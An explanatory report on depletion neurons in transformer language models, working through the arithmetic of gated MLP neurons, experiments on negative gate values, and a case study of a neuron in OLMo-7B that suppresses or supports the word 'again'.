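# Depletion neurons in language models: how a neuron can suppress a word it also supports

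## How a neuron reads and changes a language model's prediction

A depletion neuron is a small computing unit inside a language model that responds to a pattern in the model's internal state and then adds roughly the opposite pattern back. Sometimes the pattern stands for a word that the model is close to predicting, so the neuron responds because the word looks likely and then makes it less likely. This seems odd, since training adjusts every part of the model toward better predictions. One such neuron, whose output concerns the word "again", even lowers that word's score in some contexts and raises it in others, with the same weights. The explanation is mostly arithmetic, and it starts with how a language model predicts the next word of a text.

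### The running state and the provisional guess

These language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute, at each position, the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The model first looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for the token at that position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each block computes another vector of the same length and adds it to the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it.

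Before a block reads the stream, the model applies layer normalization. It subtracts the vector's mean from each number and divides by the standard deviation (some models skip the subtraction), which gives every vector about the same length. A neuron reads this normalized vector but adds its output to the unnormalized one. If the unnormalized vector were twice as long but pointed the same way, the neuron would add the same output, which would change the vector's direction only about half as much.

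After the last layer the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by an output matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the step as

probabilities = Softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(x))

where x is the final state of the stream. The multiplication gives each token a score, called its logit, which is the dot product of the token's row with the normalized stream. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. So every token has a direction in the stream, and the further the stream points along that direction, the higher the token's score. Adding some of the "review" direction raises the score of "review". Adding the negative of that direction lowers it.

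Researchers can also apply this last step to the stream at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. It gives a probability distribution at each layer, which researchers can treat as the model's provisional prediction of the next token. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) connects the technique to iterative inference, an older idea about networks that add their layers' outputs together. According to this idea, each layer moves the state slightly in a direction that reduces the prediction error. The logit lens's main weakness is that later layers may undo what it shows. For example, Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) found that some components in a four-layer transformer consistently removed the output of earlier ones.

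### Plain neurons and gated neurons

An MLP is a bank of neurons working in parallel. A plain neuron has two weight vectors, each as long as the stream. The input vector w_in serves for reading: its dot product with the normalized stream x measures how strongly x points along w_in. An activation function f turns that number into another one, and the neuron adds that many copies of its output vector w_out to the stream:

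contribution = f(w_in · x) × w_out

This leaves out the constant offsets that some models include. The simplest choice of f is ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two smoother versions are common. GELU(z) is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Swish(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)). Both stay close to ReLU, except that they dip slightly below zero when z is negative. A plain neuron therefore adds a positive multiple of w_out when the stream contains the direction it reads, and almost nothing otherwise.

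Most recent open models use a gated neuron, which has a second reading vector, w_gate. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, which presents a tool for inspecting such neurons, give its contribution as

contribution = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

A gated neuron's activation is Swish(g) × i, where g = w_gate · x is the gate value and i = w_in · x is the input value. Because no function is applied to i, the activation can be large and negative as easily as large and positive. When it is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector. A plain GELU neuron can subtract very little of its output vector, since GELU never falls below about −0.17.

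Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve gated models. Their Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models use the Swish form above, known as SwiGLU, and their Gemma models use GELU instead of Swish (GeGLU). *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a paper on detecting factual hallucinations from neuron activity, also treats the Mistral, Qwen and Llama models it tests as gated. Much of the earlier research on neurons used GPT-2 and Pythia, which have plain GELU neurons with two vectors. Findings about those two vectors do not automatically apply to gated neurons, which have three.

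Since weight vectors have the same length as the stream, one can also multiply a weight vector by W_U and list the tokens whose directions it most resembles. This is how a neuron gets labeled as being "about" the word "review". The method is still in use: Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from the observation that neurons for a single coherent concept give extreme scores to a few tokens when projected this way. But many neurons have little direct effect on the next-token scores. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained three models of 405 million parameters each and classified every neuron in them. Only about one in twelve moved the next-token scores by more than their cutoff, a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the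 layers. Most of the neurons below the cutoff acted on neurons in later layers. A word label is therefore more reliable for a neuron near the end of the model than for one in an earlier layer.

### Enrichment and depletion

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It doesn't depend on their lengths. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a residual stream, two directions picked at random usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.5 or −0.5 is a strong alignment.

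Gerstner and Schütze compare each neuron's input vector with its output vector. In an enrichment neuron, cos(w_in, w_out) is clearly positive, and the neuron adds more of what it read. In a depletion neuron, the cosine is clearly negative, and the neuron removes some of what it read. They set the cutoffs at 0.5 and −0.5, which they describe as fairly permissive.

A stream with two coordinates can show the difference. Let the first coordinate be the direction for "review", let the stream be (2, 1), and ignore normalization. A plain ReLU neuron with input vector (1, 0) has a reading of 2, so its activation is also 2. If its output vector is (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5, the cosine with the input vector is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The neuron adds 2 × (0.4, 0.3) = (0.8, 0.6), and the stream becomes (2.8, 1.6), which is enrichment. If the output vector is (−0.4, 0.3) instead, the trigger and activation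 stay the same, but the cosine is −0.8. The neuron then adds (−0.8, 0.6), and the stream becomes (1.2, 1.6), which is depletion.

With a gate, the subtraction grows faster as the first coordinate increases. If the gate vector is also (1, 0), then g and i are both 2, Swish(2) is about 1.76, and the activation, Swish(g) times i, is about 3.52. The depletion neuron now adds (−1.41, 1.06) and leaves (0.59, 2.06). Because g and i both equal the first coordinate, the activation rises roughly with its square when it is clearly positive. The neuron would subtract only 0.29 from a first coordinate of 1, but it would subtract 3.43 from a first coordinate of 3, pushing it below zero.

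The second coordinate rises in all these cases, which is realistic. Gurnee and colleagues found that input-output cosines in GPT-2 and Pythia rarely fall outside about ±0.8. At a cosine of −0.5, three quarters of the output vector's squared length is perpendicular to the input vector. So a real depletion neuron removes some of one direction while adding something else. Similarly, in an example from Gerstner and Schütze, an enrichment neuron might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin".

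Gerstner and Schütze call it depletion when the gate vector lines up with the input and output vectors, and conditional depletion when the gate vector is roughly at right angles to them. In their illustration of conditional depletion, the gate responds to signs that a verb comes next, and the neuron acts on "review" only then. Both kinds fit the broad definition, in which the output vector points strongly against the input vector.

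Enrichment neurons are easier to understand than depletion neurons. In OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from zero, neuron 4737 in layer 28 promotes "review" when "review" is already present in the stream. This happens, for example, at the line break after the description of an e-book, where a review often follows. Depletion neurons involve what the same paper calls an "apparent" conflict between the provisional prediction and what the neuron promotes. They are also easy to confuse with suppression neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues define by the output vector alone, as neurons that lower the scores of some set of tokens.

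### Removing something by adding its opposite

Such neurons can be useful to a model because its stream is additive. No layer can overwrite the stream or clear part of it, so whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum "unless another layer actively deletes it", as Elhage and colleagues put it. A layer can delete something only by adding its negative. Suppose the stream contains an amount t of some direction d of length 1, and a ReLU neuron has w_in = d and w_out = −c × d. For positive t, and again without normalization, the neuron adds −c × t of the direction and leaves (1 − c) × t. The amount halves if c = 0.5, becomes zero if c = 1, and keeps its size but changes sign if c = 2. The cosine between w_in and w_out is −1 in all three cases. We can therefore tell from a strongly negative cosine that a neuron works against the direction it reads, but not whether it weakens, removes or reverses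 it.

Elhage and colleagues expected space in the stream to be scarce. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. They reported "hints" that some neurons and attention heads do a kind of memory management, clearing space that other layers had filled. In a side note to the article, which is mostly about models without MLPs, they added that some MLP neurons have very negative input-output cosines, which may indicate deletion, and that these "may also be mechanisms for conditionally deleting information", active only in some cases.

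In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze credited the remark to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper whose first author is also Elhage. Their later GLUScope paper correctly credits the 2021 article, which contains the words they quoted in 2025.

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, a master's thesis at MIT, found the same pattern while studying which neurons pass information to which. Kearney compared the output vectors of neurons in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J with the input vectors in every layer, and expected output vectors to match input vectors in the next few layers. In most layers they matched best within their own layer, and many neurons' output vectors were aligned with their own input vectors, either positively or negatively. Kearney then took a few negatively aligned neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2 and ran the model on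 the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English texts. With such a neuron's output added, the readings along its input direction clustered closer to zero and tracked their original values less well. This is good evidence that these neurons remove something from the stream. But Kearney tested only a few neurons, from a layer chosen because it seemed to have the highest share of self-aligned neurons, and the measurements don't show whether the removal helps the model predict.

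Gurnee and colleagues measured the cosines more widely the next year. In GPT-2 and Pythia, almost all neurons that were active on a very high share of tokens had input and output vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions. They reported the finding under "Additional Mysteries" and offered no explanation.

### Names and signs

These neurons have several names. Kearney called them "erase" neurons and their opposites "preserve" neurons, and Gerstner and Schütze introduced "depletion" and "enrichment" in 2025. *Weakening Neurons*, which they published with Hilal AlQuabeh and Kentaro Inui in September 2026, renames them "weakening" and "strengthening" neurons. Oh and colleagues call neurons "channels" and describe them as "opposed" or "amplifying", but these terms are not exact synonyms for the others. They call a neuron opposed if its output vector lies more than 90 degrees from the direction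 it effectively responds to, averaged over real inputs. A cosine of −0.1 would qualify, so "opposed" covers many neurons that fall well short of depletion as Gerstner and Schütze first defined it. This report uses "depletion" and "enrichment".

The sign of a gated neuron's activation needs a convention too. Reverse both w_in and w_out, and the neuron does exactly what it did before:

Swish(g) × (−i) × (−w_out) = Swish(g) × i × w_out

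The cosine between w_in and w_out also stays the same, so the reversal never turns a depletion neuron into an enrichment neuron. But the activation changes sign, and so do the cosines of both vectors with w_gate, so "positive activation" is only meaningful once one of the two equivalent versions has been chosen. Reversing w_gate does change the neuron's output, even if another vector is reversed too, because Swish(−g) is not −Swish(g). From here on, this report uses the version in which w_in and w_gate point broadly the same way. In a depletion neuron whose three vectors lie nearly along one line, w_out then points against both of the others.

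## How the signs of two readings decide whether the neuron suppresses or supports

A depletion neuron's output vector always points against its input vector, but the sign of the gate value g determines whether the neuron weakens or strengthens what it reads. The signs of g and the input value i together determine whether it raises or lowers a word's score.

### What one firing does to the input value

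Take a gated neuron and ignore normalization for the moment. The neuron adds Swish(g) × i × w_out to the stream x. The dot product of the new stream with w_in gives the new input value:

new i = w_in · (x + Swish(g) × i × w_out)

= i + Swish(g) × i × (w_in · w_out)

= i × (1 + Swish(g) × (w_in · w_out))

The neuron multiplies its own input value by a factor that doesn't depend on the sign of i. It fires only once at each position and never reads the new value, but later neurons with similar input vectors do.

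In a depletion neuron, w_in · w_out is negative. If g is above zero (an open gate), Swish(g) is positive and the factor is below 1, so the input value i shrinks, whether it was positive or negative, unless the correction is so large that it overshoots zero. If g is a little below zero (a slightly closed gate), Swish(g) is slightly negative. The product of the two negative numbers is positive, so the factor is a little above 1, and i grows in magnitude and keeps its sign. The depletion neuron in the earlier two-coordinate example, where w_in · w_out = −0.4, multiplies i by about 0.30 when g = 2 and by about 1.11 when g = −1. In an enrichment neuron, an open gate instead enlarges i and a slightly closed one shrinks it.

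The correction overshoots when Swish(g) times the size of w_in · w_out exceeds 1, because the factor is then negative and i changes sign. When the product exceeds 2, i also ends up farther from zero than it began. For the neuron with w_in · w_out = −0.4, the product reaches 1 at g ≈ 2.67 and 2 at g ≈ 5.03.

Normalization changes the size of the correction, because the neuron adds its output to the unnormalized stream. If s is that stream's standard deviation, the factor, measured on the same scale as the original reading, is

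1 + Swish(g) × (w_in · w_out) / s

With s = 4, the same neuron overshoots only when Swish(g) is above 10. Streams can be much longer than the vectors that neurons add to them. In Gemma-2-2B-it, Avrahamy and colleagues report lengths of about 0.5 to 2 for output vectors and about 100 to 150 for token embeddings, from which the stream starts. (Gemma 2 models also rescale an MLP's total output before adding it, so the comparison is rough.) A single neuron therefore has to fire strongly to cancel a large component of the stream. The next normalization divides by a slightly different s, which rescales every reading by the same positive number and doesn't change its sign.

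Only gated neurons can switch from weakening to strengthening in this way. A plain GELU neuron adds i × Φ(i) × w_out, where i is its reading, including any constant offset, and Φ(i) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below i. This multiplies the reading by 1 + Φ(i) × (w_in · w_out). Since Φ(i) is always positive and w_in · w_out is negative for a depletion neuron, a plain depletion neuron always pushes its reading toward zero or past it. The depletion neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia therefore can't strengthen what they read.

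Oh and colleagues describe the effect of opposed neurons as negative feedback, and they measure it with small changes to the stream. A small change alters a gated neuron's activation through both i and g, so the direction to which the neuron effectively responds is

Swish(g) × w_in + Swish′(g) × i × w_gate

where Swish′ is the slope of Swish. The first term contains the gate value's effect directly, and they point out that it is negative on average when the gate is usually closed. A neuron can then look opposed from its weights and still amplify what it reads on real text, or the reverse. In the plain GELU models that they trained at two sizes, the sign from the weights matched the sign measured on real inputs for 96–99% of neurons. Near the input of OLMo-1B, which is gated, the two disagreed: the weights suggested amplification, but the layers' actual updates went the other way. Gates that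 are mostly closed there would produce this result, though other properties of those layers could too.

The factor also describes only one neuron, whereas all the neurons in a layer read the same stream and add their outputs together. Oh and colleagues measured how symmetric a layer's response to small changes is, since neurons that feed back on their own or each other's readings make it more symmetric. In the middle layers, only about a third of the symmetry came from neurons acting on their own readings. The rest came from pairs of neurons that read each other's outputs. A layer can therefore weaken a direction even if one of its depletion neurons strengthens it.

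### The four sign combinations

Suppose w_out is the direction of a word, such as "again", and both reading vectors point roughly against it. A positive i then means that the stream points away from "again" along w_in, and a negative i means that the stream contains some of "again". The gate value works the same way along w_gate. The following table gives the four combinations of signs, assuming that the correction doesn't overshoot.

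| g | i | Activation | What the neuron adds | Effect on the word's score | Effect on i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, any size | the word's direction | raises it | moves it toward zero |
| positive | negative | negative, any size | the opposite of the word's direction | lowers it | moves it toward zero |
| negative | positive | negative, usually weak | the opposite of the word's direction | lowers it slightly | moves it away from zero |
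| negative | negative | positive, usually weak | the word's direction | raises it slightly | moves it away from zero |

When the gate is open, the neuron counteracts what is in the stream. If the stream contains "again", the neuron subtracts some of it, which is why depletion neurons seem to oppose the model's prediction. If the stream contains "minus again", the neuron adds "again" and raises its score. When the gate is slightly closed, the neuron amplifies what is there. If g and i are both negative, both reading vectors indicate that "again" is already present, and the neuron adds a little more of it.

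The neuron therefore raises the word's score in two situations. When both readings are positive, it cancels a negative amount of the word's direction, and the word may still be an unlikely prediction. When both are negative, it supports the word by adding to a positive amount of that direction already in the stream. The activation has the same sign in both cases, so a record of activations alone can't distinguish them.

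If w_gate and w_in lay on exactly the same line, g and i would always have the same sign, and this neuron would never lower the score of "again". It would raise the score strongly when the stream pointed away from the word and weakly when it pointed toward it. Because w_gate and w_in differ, g and i can have opposite signs, with one reading indicating that the word is present and the other that it is absent. The neuron suppresses the word only in these cases.

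How often the two signs differ depends on the angle between the reading vectors and on which streams occur. If streams pointed equally often in every direction, the share of cases with different signs would be the angle divided by 180 degrees. That would be half the cases for vectors at right angles, and about a quarter for vectors with a cosine of 0.72, which are about 44 degrees apart. Real streams are far from evenly spread, however. The reading vectors of the neuron for "again" have this cosine, but about two thirds of its cases combine an open gate with a negative input value, which is only one of the two ways the signs can differ.

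Conditional depletion neurons can reverse too. In the earlier example, the gate responds to signs of a coming verb and the neuron acts on "review". When a verb seems likely, the neuron reduces "review" or "minus review", whichever is present. When a verb seems slightly unlikely, Swish(g) is slightly negative and the neuron increases whichever is present. Gerstner and Schütze note that conditional enrichment neurons reverse in the same way, weakening what they normally strengthen.

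When the activation is negative, the neuron adds −w_out, which may have its own meaning. Avrahamy and colleagues describe "dual-polarity" neurons, in which w_out resembles the directions of one group of tokens and −w_out those of another. In one test, they replace a token's initial vector in Gemma-2-2B-it with a scaled copy of w_out and let the model continue. A negative scale brings out the second group. When such a neuron has a negative activation, it suppresses the first group and also promotes the second.

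### The negative part of Swish and GELU

A slightly closed gate has only a weak effect because Swish is never far below zero. Swish(z) is z multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a fraction that approaches zero quickly as z becomes more negative. As z drops below zero, its growing size matters more at first, and the function falls to its lowest value, about −0.278, at z ≈ −1.28. After that, the shrinking fraction matters more, and the function rises back toward zero. GELU has the same shape, but its dip is shallower and narrower, reaching about −0.17 at z ≈ −0.75.

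| z | Swish(z) | GELU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.996 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 |
| −0.5 | −0.189 | −0.154 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.159 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −0.046 |
| −3 | −0.142 | −0.004 |
| −5 | −0.033 | −0.000001 |

For positive g, the magnitude of Swish(g) is e^g times that of Swish(−g). With the same input value, the neuron therefore acts about 2.7 times as strongly at g = 1 as at g = −1, and about 20 times as strongly at g = 3 as at g = −3. An open gate can subtract an unlimited amount, but a closed gate can multiply the input value by at most 1 + 0.278 × |w_in · w_out|, again ignoring normalization. For the neuron with w_in · w_out = −0.4, the largest possible increase is about 11%. In the Gemma models, which use GELU instead of Swish, it would be about 7%.

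The support also fades as g falls further, which limits what the neuron can do when both readings become more negative together. Suppose g and i are equal and negative. The activation Swish(g) × i rises to about 0.48 when both are near −2.2, then falls even though the word's direction is getting stronger. At g = i = −8 it is about 0.02. With a closed gate, an activation above 0.48 requires the input value to be much more negative than the gate value.

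Two firings of a neuron whose w_out is the direction of "again" show the difference. In the first, the gate value g is 3 and the input value i is −1.8. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so the activation is 2.86 × (−1.8) ≈ −5.1, and the neuron subtracts about five copies of w_out. In the second, g is −1.28, where a closed gate has the most effect. For an activation of +1.58, i must be 1.58 / (−0.278) ≈ −5.7. This input value is about three times as large as the first, but its effect is less than a third as strong. If w_in · w_out is −0.4 and s is 1, the first firing changes i from −1.8 to about +0.26, slightly past zero, and the second changes it from −5.7 to about −6.3.

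These values of g and i are illustrative, but the two activations are close to real ones. In Gerstner and Schütze's sample of 20 million tokens, the "again" neuron's most negative activation was −5.12, and its largest activation with both readings negative was 1.58. Because Swish never falls below −0.278, the input value in the second case must have been −5.7 or lower, whatever the gate value was. The neuron supported "again" in a context where the stream pointed strongly toward that word along w_in.

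A small addition can still matter when two words have nearly equal scores, but it is easy to overlook. The neuron's largest activation was 3.48, in a context with no obvious connection to "again", so a tool that collected only the extreme activations would not have shown the supporting cases. GLUScope therefore collects examples for each sign combination separately. Gerstner and Schütze also used its data to show that the gate tends to be open more often when the cosine between w_in and w_out is more negative, so the supporting cases are probably a minority for most depletion neurons.

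### Negative gate values, input values and activations

Discussions of gated neurons use "negative" for three different things. A negative gate value means that the stream points away from w_gate. The neuron then has only a weak effect, unless the input value is very large, and a depletion neuron strengthens what it reads. A negative input value means that the stream points away from w_in, which reverses the direction of the neuron's output without limiting its strength. A negative activation means that the neuron subtracts its output vector, which happens when exactly one of the gate and input values is negative.

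The sign of Swish(g) is easy to confuse with the sign of the activation. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze consider a neuron that reads "review" in a stream weakly containing "minus review", and write that it gets a "weak negative activation". They correctly conclude that an enrichment neuron then adds "review" and a depletion neuron adds "minus review". But if both reading vectors point toward "review", g and i are both negative, so Swish(g) is negative and the activation, which is the product of Swish(g) and i, is positive.

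The 2025 paper and the GLUScope paper use opposite sign conventions for the "again" neuron, which can be confusing. The GLUScope paper reverses both w_in and w_out, so the peak activation changes from +5.12 to −5.12 and the supporting activations change from negative to positive. The gate values stay the same.

Some papers use "pre-activation" for the input to Swish or GELU. In a gated neuron that is g, and in a plain neuron it is the reading along w_in. A "negative pre-activation" in Llama is therefore a negative gate value, and the neuron's activation may have either sign.

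### Evidence that models use the negative region

Researchers long treated the dip below zero as unimportant. Gerstner and Schütze quote a 2023 paper by Gurnee and colleagues that described GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU" and called for case studies of neurons that rely on its negative values. If gated neurons used ReLU in place of Swish, they would output zero whenever g was negative, and the supporting cases would disappear. Gerstner and Schütze presented the "again" neuron as the first case, to their knowledge, in which negative values of Swish have an important function. But they chose this neuron partly because its weights were easy to interpret, and a single example doesn't show that the model as a whole depends on such values.

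In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale, mainly in three gated models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base. They ran Wikipedia text through each model, recorded every neuron's gate values and rescaled them to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they computed the Wasserstein distance between these values and a standard normal distribution. This is roughly the average distance the values would have to move for the two distributions to match. The neurons with the largest distances, which they call Wasserstein neurons, tend to give very different readings to similar inputs, and much of their unusual distribution lies below zero.

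In the main experiment, Kong and colleagues took the top 1% of these neurons in every layer and replaced each negative gate value with zero, which silenced the neurons only when their gates were closed. As one control, they made the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. As another, they changed the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances in the same way, adding more until the model's perplexity had risen as much as in the main experiment. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make prediction as hard.) The second control required changing about half of all neurons in Mistral, 35–40% in Llama and 20% in Qwen.

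Two tests measured grammar. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and TSE has about 350,000 pairs that test subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns, and words such as "ever" that need a suitable context. The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

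| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top 1% Wasserstein | Perplexity-matched | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

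On TSE, Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance, while neither control hurt their performance. Perplexity also rose. When Kong and colleagues changed the top 2% of neurons instead, perplexity doubled in Llama and Mistral, as it did in Qwen at 5%. Llama's extra prediction errors, compared with the matched control, were concentrated on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles.

They also gave the models eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness. In Llama the pattern reversed, with the matched control lowering the average score by about 11 points and the Wasserstein change lowering it by about 4. They conclude that the negative gate values of these few neurons matter especially for grammar. The evidence is weaker in Qwen, where the losses on grammar were much smaller and the Wasserstein change did slightly more damage than the matched control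 on the other tests too (an average of about 2.0 points against 1.7). Still, silencing 1% of Qwen's neurons when their gates were closed did measurable harm, while the same change to random neurons did almost none.

Kong and colleagues then changed other parts of the function. Replacing Swish with ReLU for positive gate values made little difference, so the slight curve on that side is unimportant. Setting the positive values to zero did more damage than setting the negative ones to zero, as one would expect if the open gate carries most of the information. The largest effect came from reversing the sign of Swish's negative values in the top 2% of neurons, which raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. By the factor derived above, this change makes a neuron weaken a direction it would have strengthened, and vice versa. Part of the damage is unsurprising, since reversing a value changes it twice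 as much as setting it to zero. But the rise was hundreds of times larger than the doubling when they set these values to zero in Llama and Mistral, so later parts of the model seem to depend on the direction of these small outputs.

The experiments on Pythia's plain GELU neurons suggest that one use of the negative region is to separate similar inputs. Kong and colleagues looked at a neuron in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B and found the pairs of similar inputs that it separated most. These pairs mostly involved function words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of the top ten, both readings were negative but differed in size. GELU turns a very negative reading into almost zero and a mildly negative one into perhaps −0.15, so the two stay different, whereas ReLU would turn both into zero. Such pairs were less common in Llama, where the neurons mostly separated inputs by giving one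 a positive reading and the other a negative one. Kong and colleagues also caution that setting negative values to zero naturally does the most damage to pairs in which both are negative, so that test alone can't show that these pairs are especially important for grammar.

Kong and colleagues did not specifically select depletion neurons in any of these experiments. They chose neurons by the distribution of their readings and didn't compare input vectors with output vectors, so their sample may include depletion neurons, enrichment neurons and many that are neither. Silencing a neuron whenever g is negative removes its output whatever the sign of i, so in a neuron like the one for "again" it would remove both the weak support for the word and the weak suppression of it. In Llama, altering the early layers damaged grammar most, whereas the "again" neuron is in the last layer of its model.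 Their results make it more plausible that a weakly negative gate value can matter in a depletion neuron, but the evidence that it makes such a neuron support a word comes from the "again" neuron.

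## A worked case: the neuron for the word "again"

The "again" neuron is number 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B-0424, a model whose developers also published its training texts. Layer 31 is the last layer, followed only by the final normalization and the output matrix, so no later layer can undo what the neuron adds. We can therefore tell from the sign of its activation whether it pushes the score of "again" up or down, although other neurons in the same layer may push the opposite way.

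### Choosing a neuron with a clear label

In their 2025 study, Gerstner and Schütze wanted a readable example of each of their six classes of neuron, which include depletion and conditional depletion. For each neuron in OLMo-7B, they computed the cosine between w_out and every token's direction, then the kurtosis of these cosines. The kurtosis is high when w_out lines up with a handful of tokens and is almost unrelated to the rest. They kept only neurons with an excess kurtosis above about 231, compared with 0 for a normal distribution, which left 1,729 of the model's 352,256 neurons. They then chose the neuron with the highest kurtosis in each class, except for one class where they used a slightly different rule.

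This procedure favors neurons near the end of the model that act on a single word, so the "again" neuron is probably easier to interpret than most depletion neurons.

A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, so w_out alone doesn't show whether the neuron usually promotes or suppresses its tokens. Gerstner and Schütze guessed this from the reading vectors, w_gate and w_in. If the two point broadly the same way, g and i should usually have the same sign, and the neuron should usually add w_out. They call this guess "not very trustworthy". Using it, they labelled 73 of OLMo-7B's 243 plain depletion neurons as promoting a set of tokens, and none as suppressing one. The "again" neuron is among the 73, so its weights suggest it should mostly promote "again".

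### The weights in two sign conventions

The table gives the neuron's weights and strongest activations under the opposite sign conventions of the 2025 and 2026 papers.

| | 2025 signs | 2026 signs |
|---|---|---|
| w_out resembles | "minus again" | "again" |
| w_in resembles | "again" | "minus again" |
| w_gate resembles | "minus again" | "minus again" |
| cos(w_gate, w_in) | −0.7164 | 0.7164 |
| cos(w_gate, w_out) | 0.7218 | −0.7218 |
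| cos(w_in, w_out) | −0.8542 | −0.8542 |
| Strongest activation before "Meanwhile" | 5.12 | −5.12 |
| Strongest activation on "door" | −3.48 | 3.48 |

Both columns describe the same neuron and the same events. All signs below follow the 2026 convention, in which w_in and w_gate point broadly the same way.

With these signs, w_out lies closest to "again" and a few similar tokens, such as the capitalized "Again". The reading vectors, w_in and w_gate, point roughly the opposite way. They are 31 and 44 degrees, respectively, from the exact opposite of w_out, and 44 degrees from each other. About a quarter of w_out's squared length lies outside the plane that contains w_in and w_gate, so whenever the neuron fires, it also adds or subtracts a component that neither reading vector measures.

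Neurons of this kind normally read against a word and write toward it. With the signs aligned this way, the output vectors of all 73 depletion neurons labeled as promoting tokens point toward their tokens.

### What the neuron does in real text

To see how the neuron behaves, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on a random sample of Dolma, its training data. The sample contains 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each, about 20 million tokens in total. For every neuron, they recorded how often each combination of signs occurred, along with the average and extreme values of g, i and the activation. They also kept the 16 texts with the most extreme values in each combination, using each text at most once per list. The GLUScope website shows these records for a few selected neurons, and its code can produce a page for any other neuron without rerunning the model on the whole sample.

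The "again" neuron produced the following results.

| Gate value g | Input value i | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Contexts of the strongest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers its score | the next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | raises its score | "again" comes next or would fit, for example after "once" |
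| positive | positive | part of the remaining 15% | raises its score | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | part of the remaining 15% | lowers its score | no clear pattern |

The signs of g and i differed on at least two thirds of the tokens, although Gerstner and Schütze had expected them to agree most of the time. The neuron mostly suppresses "again", even though it is classified as promoting the word based on its weights.

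The strongest suppression, at −5.12, came at the end of a sentence about someone jumping off the roof of a Los Angeles apartment building, just before the word "Meanwhile". Other strong cases were also often on punctuation, just before an adverb that began a new sentence or clause. In 2025, Gerstner and Schütze suggested that the neuron may keep the model from predicting "again" where a fairly similar word fits. This is arithmetically plausible. If the directions for "again" and "meanwhile" overlap, subtracting the "again" direction lowers both words' scores but lowers the score for "again" more, and the probabilities depend only on the gap between scores.

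They offered this as a possibility and did not test it by altering the neuron. In 2026 they were more cautious, writing that the pattern is "not obviously related" to "again". The explanation also rests on the strongest examples, but the combination as a whole covers about 13.5 million tokens. "Again" can't have been a serious candidate at most of those positions, so preventing confusion between similar adverbs explains at most a small part of what the neuron does there.

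The supporting cases, with both readings negative, are much weaker, at most 1.58, but more clearly connected to the word. In many of the strongest ones, "again" was the actual next token or a plausible one. A typical example is the token "once", which often begins "once again". The 2025 paper describes "again" as weakly present in the stream before the neuron fires, and the 2026 paper describes it as already highly ranked. These descriptions are compatible because the gate value is only slightly negative in these cases, but the input value can be strongly negative, and a word can rank highly without being the top prediction. According to Gerstner and Schütze, the neuron then makes the correct word more likely.

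We can be sure of the direction of this effect because the neuron adds a positive multiple of w_out and no later layer changes that contribution. We are less sure of the effect's size, because the change in a word's score also depends on the length of w_out, its overlap with the word's direction, and the scale of the final normalization.

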